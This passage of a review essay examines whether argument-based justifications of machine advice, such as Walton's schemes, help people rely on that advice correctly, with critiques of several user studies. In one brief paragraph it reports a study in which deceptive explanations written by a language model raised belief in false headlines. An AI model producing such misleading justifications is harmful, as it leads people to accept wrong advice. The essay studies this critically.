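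The students rated the quality of the explanation at 2.87, 3.75 and 4.35 out of 5 respectively, and their overall satisfaction at 3.30, 3.60 and 4.15. The three groups differed significantly on four of the twelve measures, which did not include trust. In the main analysis, the argument version did significantly better than the first version on all four, but not significantly better than the second on any. Naveed and colleagues do not report whether the students chose the camera that best met the requirements they were given.

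The argument version also contained more information than the others, so the students may have liked the extra facts rather than their arrangement under Toulmin's model. To tell which, the study would have needed a fourth group that saw the same facts in a plain list.

The students had also filled in a 40-item questionnaire that scored them separately on intuitive and rational thinking. Naveed and colleagues conclude that arguments help intuitive thinkers, while rational thinkers make up their minds regardless of the explanation. Their statistics support only part of this. The effect of the explanation varied with the intuition score, but the analysis apparently treated nearly every score as its own category, leaving very little data for estimating chance variation. The published comparisons are between the three explanations, not between intuitive and other students.

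The claim about rational thinkers seems to rest on a misreading. The researchers found no sign that the explanations' effect varied with the rationality score. If it didn't vary, the explanations mattered about as much to highly rational students as to everyone else. To show that rational thinkers were unaffected, the researchers would have needed to find that the effect shrank as the score rose.

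*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) moved this line of work closer to Walton by using his model of explanation as a dialogue. It varied how interactive the explanations were and how they appeared on screen, but not which argumentation scheme they followed.

### Formal arguments in plain English

The designers of systems such as CONSULT assume that readers will accept the same arguments that are acceptable under the program's formal rules. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested that assumption in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*. They recruited 366 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. More than half failed a short English test, and 161 finished the experiment.

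Each participant read one of eight texts. In the short texts, A argues for a claim, B argues against it, and there is some reason to prefer B's argument, so the formal theory accepts it. The longer texts add something that undermines B's argument or the reason for preferring it, and the theory then leaves the question open. In the short political text, for instance, a politician says that a region's citizens would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document showing that they wouldn't be. In the longer one, a moderator adds that several economists dispute the document in more recent research.

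| Topic | Short text: readers who sided with B | Longer text: readers who could not tell |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Political debate | 63% | 68% |
| Used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romance | 69% | 16% |

Over all four topics, 62 per cent of readers gave the answer the theory prescribes for the short texts and 48 per cent did so for the longer ones. Cerutti and colleagues call the 48 per cent a majority, but the prescribed answer was only the most common of three. The results fit the theory least for the longer romance text, where 48 per cent of readers sided with A. The researchers suggest that people may reason differently about personal and risky matters, or that the text's slightly different logical form was responsible.

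The political texts match Walton's schemes more closely than the researchers intended, since the researchers mention the schemes only as material for future work. The financial expert's case is an argument from expert opinion, and the moderator raises the consistency question, with evidence. Twelve of the 19 readers of the short text sided with the expert, compared with two of the 19 readers of the longer one. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Most readers of the longer text said they couldn't tell who was right, and only four sided with the politician. Walton's theory predicts this result when a critical question has no good answer. But the result comes from one topic and 38 readers, and the argument came from a person on television rather than a machine.

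Readers also raised doubts that the texts didn't mention. Of those who got the short weather text, 45 per cent said they couldn't tell who was right, and one said that "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate". The short texts about weather, cars and romance have the same logical form, but when readers rated from 1 to 7 whether B was more trustworthy than A, the median was 6 for weather, 6.5 for cars and 2 for romance. The same template could convince people on one subject and fail on another, because readers bring knowledge that the program doesn't have.

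### Auditors and stock pickers

Interest in justifying a program's advice goes back to expert systems, which apply rules written by people. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. They based three kinds of explanation on a theoretical model of argument. A trace lists the steps the system took to reach its conclusion, a justification gives the reasons for the rules it applied, and a strategy explanation describes its overall approach to the problem.

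Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The auditors responded more to reasons for the conclusion than to a trace, which is a faithful account of how the system reached it. The experiment measured the change in their beliefs but did not establish whether they were right to change their minds. Ye and Johnson expect the result to carry over to other fields where decisions are consequential and hard to check. In those fields, bad advice with a persuasive justification would also be hard to catch.

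Biran and McKeown did check the answers. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017), they used a logistic regression model that predicts whether a company's share price will rise or fall over the next ten business days. Their program writes a justification by comparing two quantities for each input:

- Effect = θᵢxᵢ, the same product of coefficient and value that Berman uses.
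- Importance = θᵢ times the input's average value in past cases with the predicted outcome.

An input with a high effect and high importance is normal evidence for the prediction. One with high importance but a low effect is missing evidence, because it usually supports such predictions but doesn't here. An input that counts against the prediction is counter-evidence. The program describes each input with a template such as "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction" and may add a sentence about it from Wikipedia. By listing missing evidence and counter-evidence, the text gives the reader some of the information a critical question would bring out, though it does not use Walton's schemes.

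The researchers asked 33 online workers with no special knowledge of finance whether they would buy or avoid anonymised stocks, and promised bonuses to the two who made the most virtual money. The workers answered 1,948 questions.

| What the workers saw | Correct choices | Agreed with the model | Said the information helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 23.9% | 85.2% | 45.8% |
| With a chart | 28.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
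| With the written justification | 29.1% | 84.0% | 75.4% |
| With both | 32.2% | 81.3% | 84.4% |

Adding the text to the chart significantly increased the workers' correct choices, while they did about equally well with the text alone and the chart alone. They agreed with the model slightly less often as they saw more information. Biran and McKeown take this as a sign that the justifications helped people notice when the model was wrong.

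Every group did far worse than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The paper reports what share of the stocks that workers bought went up and what share of the rising stocks they bought, which together imply that about 79 per cent of the stocks rose in those two weeks. Workers bought only about 22 per cent of stocks when they saw the prediction alone and 31 per cent when they saw both aids. Buying every stock would have beaten all four groups. The additional purchases went mostly to stocks that rose, so the justifications do seem to have helped a little, but the workers' choices were still very poor.

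The figures are also hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy of 58.5 per cent. A worker who agrees with the model 85 per cent of the time can be at most 15 percentage points less accurate than the model. So the model must have been right about no more than 39 per cent of these stocks, unless the researchers calculated accuracy in some unusual way. The result is at best weak evidence that a written justification helps people judge predictions.

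### Messages made from Walton's schemes

The only experiments that compared several of Walton's schemes by name used the program ArguMessage. A user enters a little information, and the program writes a message that follows a chosen scheme to encourage a change of behaviour. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019) report in *Is ArguMessage effective?* that people were generally satisfied with the messages they produced, except those based on argument from memory and argument from values. The researchers dropped these two schemes after the first study.

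In a companion paper, *Can I Influence You?* (2019), Thomas, Masthoff and Oren used five ArguMessage texts on healthy eating and five on email security to develop a questionnaire on persuasiveness. Ninety-two people gave 249 ratings of the first set, and 134 people gave 573 ratings of the second. The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Scheme | Healthy-eating message, shortened | Healthy eating | Email security |
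|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | You want to eat healthily, so you are committed to reading labels | 4.68 | 3.84 |
| Expert opinion | A nutritionist recommends a daily log of calories | 4.63 | 5.00 |
| Practical reasoning | Cutting out added sugar and white flour helps you lose weight | 4.32 | 4.08 |
| Sunk cost | You committed earlier to eating vegetables with every serving | 4.21 | 3.94 |
| Position to know | A college football star suggests a high-protein diet | 3.63 | 4.41 |

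Expert opinion ranked first for email and a close second for food, while commitment ranked first for food and last for email. Thomas and colleagues conclude that a scheme's persuasiveness depends on the subject, and that researchers should study individual schemes instead of broad categories such as "authority". That category includes both expert opinion and position to know, which received the highest and lowest quality ratings, respectively, among the food messages.

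This recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment can't show how persuasive any scheme is. Each scheme had only one message per topic, and each message gave different advice. People who disliked the position-to-know message may have disliked the scheme, the high-protein diet or the football star. One of the scheme's critical questions is whether the source is in a position to know, and a football star probably isn't when the topic is nutrition. The email message for the same scheme cites a colleague who has attended security training, and the scheme rose from last place to second. Thomas and colleagues suggest that people may trust experienced sources more on computer security than on food, but a better-chosen source would explain the result just as well.

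The analysis also appears to treat each rating as coming from a different person, although most people rated several messages, so the significance tests are unreliable. Participants rated statements such as whether a message "has the potential to influence user behavior", but the study did not measure whether they ate more vegetables.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would not settle the question about machine outputs. Someone reading a message about vegetables probably already thinks that eating them is good for her, whereas someone reading a justification of a loan refusal has to decide whether to accept, on a program's word, a judgement that may be mistaken.

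### The comparison that is missing

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies Walton's scheme while keeping the facts of the case the same, though some have come close. Liedeker and colleagues showed the same patients' cases with three kinds of sentence, but to only eight doctors. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) varied the reasoning pattern of AI explanations, including analogies and counterfactuals, in a study of more than 200 people, but did not use Walton's schemes. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) used three online experiments to compare a neutral tone with other tones when an AI recommends, gives an opinion or advises, and the same approach would work for schemes.

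Such an experiment could use Dana's loan. Every participant would see the same file, with her score of 0.31, the bank's limit of 0.20, the model's past record, her card debt and the default rate of applicants with similar debt. Everyone would also read the same conclusion, that her risk is presumably above the bank's limit. Only the reasons for that conclusion would differ, and the researchers would assign them at random.

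| Version | Reasons given |
|---|---|
| No reasons | None |
| Expert opinion | The bank's model has a good record of predicting who repays, and it puts Dana's risk at 0.31 |
| Sign | People with as much card debt as Dana generally default more often than the bank allows, and she has that much |
| Cause to effect | Card debt as large as Dana's generally makes people default, and she has that much |

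The last two versions differ by only a few words, so comparing them would isolate the effect of the causal claim. Researchers could ask participants, for example, whether Dana's risk would fall if her aunt paid off the cards. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the file. If more people said yes after reading the causal version, the template would have led them to believe something the bank doesn't know to be true.

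Each scheme would need many applicants and several wordings, so that the result does not depend on a single example such as the football star. Some files should contain a flaw that a critical question for one of the schemes would expose. For expert opinion, the applicant could be self-employed when the model's training data included no self-employed people. For cause to effect, a partner's income could cover the payments. Half the participants would also get their scheme's critical questions. If Walton is right about what the questions are for, these participants should catch more flaws, mainly the ones those questions address. The researchers should compare participants by what they were offered, whether or not they used it. The chatbot study did not do this in its main analysis.

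The experiment is affordable. Suppose 60 per cent of decisions are correct with one version and 70 per cent with another. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference takes about 350 independent decisions per version. If each person judges m applicants and one person's decisions have a correlation of ρ, the number must grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten applicants per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 67 people per version, or about 270 for all four. Adding the critical questions would double the total, and correcting for multiple comparisons would raise it further.

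A scheme determines both which facts an explanation mentions and how it arranges them into an argument. An experiment that holds the facts constant by letting everyone read the whole file tests only the arrangement, and the effect may be small. A real refusal letter contains only the facts that its template calls for, so a second experiment should give each group just its own reasons, without the file. If the versions had different effects only in the second experiment, template designers would need to worry less about the form of the argument and more about which facts it leaves out.

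## Whether a persuasive justification leads to correct reliance

Suppose a bank rewords its refusal letters and fewer applicants complain. The new wording may have persuaded applicants that the refusals are right, only made them feel better informed, or helped them understand how the bank uses its model. Or it may have led them to accept the right refusals and challenge the wrong ones, which is correct reliance. The fall in complaints could result from any of these effects, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

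Each outcome needs its own test. Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people whether they agree, and can ask them to rate how informed they feel. To measure understanding, they need questions with right answers, such as whether Dana's risk would fall if her aunt paid off her cards. To measure correct reliance, they have to include some wrong advice and record whether people follow it.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a wrong decision. If a bank refuses 1,000 applicants with Dana's score of 0.31, 690 of them would have repaid. Judged by what the borrowers would have done, those 690 refusals were wrong. Judged by the evidence the bank had, and counting only its profit, all 1,000 were right, because each loan had an expected loss of £825. A diagnosis is easier to score, since the patient either had a seizure or didn't.

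### How acceptance can rise while decisions get worse

In an invented example, a program tells doctors whether each of 100 patients had an epileptic seizure or an ordinary faint, and it is right about 80 of them. Some doctors see only the diagnosis, and others also read a persuasive reason for it.

| | Diagnosis only | With a persuasive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program right (80 patients): doctors follow it | 76 | 79 |
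| Program wrong (20 patients): doctors follow it | 6 | 14 |
| Patients for whom doctors follow the program | 82 | 93 |
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 85 |

There are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects a wrong one reaches the right one. The reasons lead doctors to follow three more pieces of right advice and eight more pieces of wrong advice, for a net loss of five correct diagnoses. Agreement rises from 82 to 93 per cent, which could look like a success in a study that measured only agreement. Doctors already accept nearly all the right advice without the reasons, so the reasons can hardly help there, but they can mislead doctors in many of the 20 cases where the advice is wrong.

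Overall accuracy can also hide a change in reliance. If the reasons had led doctors to follow four more right diagnoses and four more wrong ones, the doctors would still have made 90 correct diagnoses. Researchers therefore need to report the first two rows separately.

If a justification were so persuasive that doctors always followed the program's advice, they would be as accurate as the program, at 80 out of 100. This would make the doctors in the table less accurate, because they catch most of the program's errors, but it would improve the accuracy of doctors who would otherwise get 70 right.

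### Experiments on wrong advice and wrong conclusions

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the explanations did not increase that gain. The AI systems they used are long out of date, though the way people respond to reasons has probably changed less.

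Language models can write a fluent reason for a false claim as easily as for a true one. Danry and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect belief in news headlines. Deceptive explanations from a language model changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. People found the explanations less credible when the logic was invalid. If readers treat invalid logic as a sign that something is wrong, a template that corrects the logic of an argument for a false claim makes the falsehood harder to notice.

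Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that people who read counterfactual explanations of a program's predictions became more likely to think that the program's inputs were causes in the real world, although the program had learned only correlations. A note pointing this out weakened the effect. A justification that follows Walton's scheme for argument from cause to effect would probably mislead people more, because it mentions causes, while a counterfactual such as "with no card debt, your score would have been 0.17" does not. The two experiments did not compare these kinds of explanation.

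People also draw mistaken conclusions about the model itself. *Explanation Navigator* reports interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change as one input varied. They mostly read the explanations correctly, but when a question went beyond what an explanation showed, they seldom said that they couldn't tell. Seven assumed that the inputs changed in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. Four inferred from the attribution whether changing an input would raise or lower the score, which an attribution doesn't show.

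The participants didn't know how the tools produced the explanations, so they guessed, as listeners do when a speaker leaves out a premise. Seeing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct their guesses. One participant misread the curves and, because they seemed to agree with the attribution, took them as confirmation.

The researchers then tested 316 people online. Six of the ten test questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Before the test, some participants practised with a chatbot. One version told them when a question went beyond the explanation and why, and a fuller version also showed them another explanation that did answer it.

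| What participants had before the test | Unanswerable questions recognised, attribution | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also answered the question another way | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People took the test without the chatbot, so the improvement reflects what they had learned. They also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so the improvement did not come only from saying "cannot tell" more often. For attributions, accuracy on those questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent with the full chatbot.

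Participants' ratings did not reflect how well they understood the explanations. All three groups rated the explanations about equally easy to understand. Those who had learned only about the limits of the attribution rated it less detailed than people with no chatbot did, even though they understood it better. A bank that chose its wording by customer satisfaction might therefore delete the most useful sentence in the letter. The participants never had to accept or reject a score, so the experiment measured understanding but not reliance.

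### Showing people the critical questions

Walton's critical questions seem like a natural safeguard, since he meant them to find the weak point in an argument that seems plausible. But nobody seems to have tested whether showing people these questions beside a machine's justification helps them rely on it more correctly.

The questions could also do harm. Suppose the doctors who read persuasive reasons also get a list of critical questions, and the list makes them warier of all the program's diagnoses. They now follow 9 of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 14, but only 71 of the 80 right ones instead of 79, so correct diagnoses fall from 85 to 82. The list helps only if the doubts it raises fall mainly on the program's errors, and that depends on whether the reader can find the answers. A doctor who reads "Has this patient's EEG been normal before?" can look it up. Dana has no way to check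 whether the bank's training data included people like her, so a question about it might lead her to distrust every refusal or to stop reading the questions.

It would therefore be better to print the answers, and the evidence for them, next to the questions. The *Explanation Navigator* results support this, because pointing out a gap helped people and filling it helped them more. However, the bank would write the answers, or could use a language model to write them, and many models produce fluent defences of a position whether or not their first reasons were good. Someone other than the bank would need to check a sample of the answers against the records.

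*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes having the machine ask the questions. Language models have been described as "stochastic parrots", which produce likely text without understanding it. The paper calls for "reasonable parrots" that make users think instead of persuading them of a decision. Its prompt has a model play four characters. The Socratic parrot questions the user's starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts their arguments, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies.

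In Musi and colleagues' example, a child wants to convince her parents that she needs a new smartphone. An ordinary chatbot gave her a strategy at once, without asking her age or why she wanted the phone. The parrots asked for her reasons. When she answered that all her friends had new phones, they pointed out that this was a weak argument. Three models produced broadly similar dialogues, although Llama 3.1 used only two of the four characters. These sample dialogues are the only trial Musi and colleagues report, so nobody knows whether the parrots improve anyone's thinking.

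The dialogues also raise a doubt about the idea. One parrot suggested that the practical benefits of a phone "might present a stronger case to your parents". The child wants the phone because her friends have one, and the parrot is helping her find a reason that sounds better. She may become more persuasive without thinking harder about whether she needs it. Dana would also need a program that questions the bank's reasoning, whereas the parrots question the user's.

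Some evidence suggests that a more demanding exchange can improve decisions. Musi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which AI assistants that followed principles of deliberation helped people make more accurate decisions about graduate admissions. They also cite work showing that language models have difficulty accepting a valid counterargument without abandoning their whole position, which would make them poorly suited to a discussion with someone who has one good objection.

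### Letting people correct the argument

A user who finds a bad answer to a critical question needs a way to act on it. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni describe ArgEval, a system in which correcting one case also changes later ones. They tried it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

A language model reads the clinical guidelines and writes general arguments for and against each treatment, with the conditions under which each applies. It also gives every argument a strength between 0 and 1. For each patient, a program then combines the strengths of the arguments that apply. If the strengths of the supporting arguments are s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined support is

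S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The program combines the attacking arguments into A in the same way. In the versions where each treatment starts at a neutral 0.5, and no argument has further arguments for or against it, the treatment's score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A).

For example, two supporting arguments of 0.7 and 0.6 give S = 0.88. With one attacking argument of 0.8, the treatment scores 0.54, which counts as a recommendation. If a doctor thinks the attacking argument is stronger and raises its value to 0.95, the score drops to 0.465 and the treatment is no longer recommended. Because the argument is general, the change applies to every later patient who meets its conditions.

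Some versions of ArgEval also used an argumentation scheme that the developers wrote with a medical expert, with three critical questions: whether the patient is free of contraindications, whether the guidelines show a net benefit, and whether no incompatible alternative is better. The language model used the questions to decide what kinds of argument to look for, and users did not see them. The developers compared eight pairs of versions that differed only in whether they used the scheme. With the scheme, the recommendations matched the expert-informed labels more often in six pairs and less often in two. In one of those two, agreement fell from 85 to 70 per cent.

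To test corrections, the developers took a version with middling results and one older patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. The arguments against a high dose of radiotherapy were correct, but the arguments for it outweighed them, so the developers adjusted the strengths. The system also had criteria for when surgery was unsuitable but did not apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, so the developers reworded two definitions. Across all 360 invented patients and nine treatments, the share of recommendations that matched the labels rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent, or about 250 more matches out of 3,240.

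The size of the gain depends heavily on how the developers generated the patients. They used every combination of values for a few facts, and tumour location had only three values, so one patient in three had a tumour in the thalamus. Such tumours are far rarer in a real clinic, so the same correction would affect fewer people. The developers also knew the right answers when they adjusted the arguments' strengths. A doctor would have to choose between a strength of 0.6 and 0.7 without knowing the right answer, and a mistaken correction would affect later patients just as a good one would. No doctors or patients have tested ArgEval, and its developers leave user studies to future work. A hospital that adopted it would need rules about who may change the shared arguments and who reviews the changes.

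If Dana lived in the EU, the law would give her some of what she needs to contest her refusal. Article 86 of the EU AI Act would let her demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that seriously affect a person and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept its general application date of 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk, and the main duties that come with them, until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anybody can use Article 86 effectively before then. The Act does not apply to systems on the market before that date unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August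 2030. Data protection law already gives people a similar right. In *Automated credit assessment*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) announced its ruling that a person refused after such an assessment must get an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision. The same court held in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

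### When persuasion is a legitimate aim

Persuading users can be a proper aim when the advice is sound. A patient who rejects a drug she needs may be harmed as much as one who accepts a drug she should avoid, and many users are less accurate than the program advising them. Musi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which GPT-4 talked people out of conspiracy beliefs with counterarguments tailored to each person's reasons for holding them.

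Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that systems which justify their decisions will gain users' trust, and that people will accept even an adverse decision if they understand the reason for it. But their own example of what can go wrong is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used an opaque algorithm to look for fraud, and it was twice as likely to flag people with double nationality. The authorities then told families to repay money that many of them had been entitled to. Better justifications might have led more of those families to accept the demands, which would have made the scandal worse.

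The bank can't avoid this problem by saving its persuasive sentences for the refusals that are right. If it knew which ones were wrong, it would correct them. So what matters is whether a given reason turns up less often when the advice is wrong. The probabilistic approach that Hahn and Tešić prefer makes this exact:

odds that the advice is right, after reading the reason = odds before × (how often the reason appears with right advice ÷ how often it appears with wrong advice)

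The diagnostic program is right about 80 patients and wrong about 20, so the odds start at 4 to 1. Suppose it prints "the EEG shows epileptic activity" for 40 of the 80 patients it gets right and for 2 of the 20 it gets wrong. The sentence is then five times as likely to appear with a right diagnosis as with a wrong one (0.5 / 0.1), so the odds rise to 20 to 1. A doctor who reads it should become about 95 per cent confident instead of 80. Suppose instead that the program prints "the symptoms are typical of this diagnosis" for every patient. That sentence is equally likely with a right or a wrong diagnosis, so it should not change her confidence. If it does persuade her, it will raise her confidence just as much in the 20 wrong diagnoses as in the 80 right ones.

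A template based on argument from expert opinion only partly meets this standard. Dana may learn from the sentence "our model has a good record" that the model is usually right. But the bank can print that sentence on every refusal, so it doesn't help her tell whether her own refusal is one of the right ones. The bank could find out which of its sentences are more helpful for this by counting, in its past records, how often each one accompanied a score that turned out to be badly wrong for people like the applicant.

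Even when a reason passes this test, a patient may accept that a drug would lower her blood pressure and still decline it because she minds the swollen ankles it causes more than the high blood pressure. Researchers who counted her refusal as a failure of reliance would confuse her judgement of the facts with her choice about what to do.
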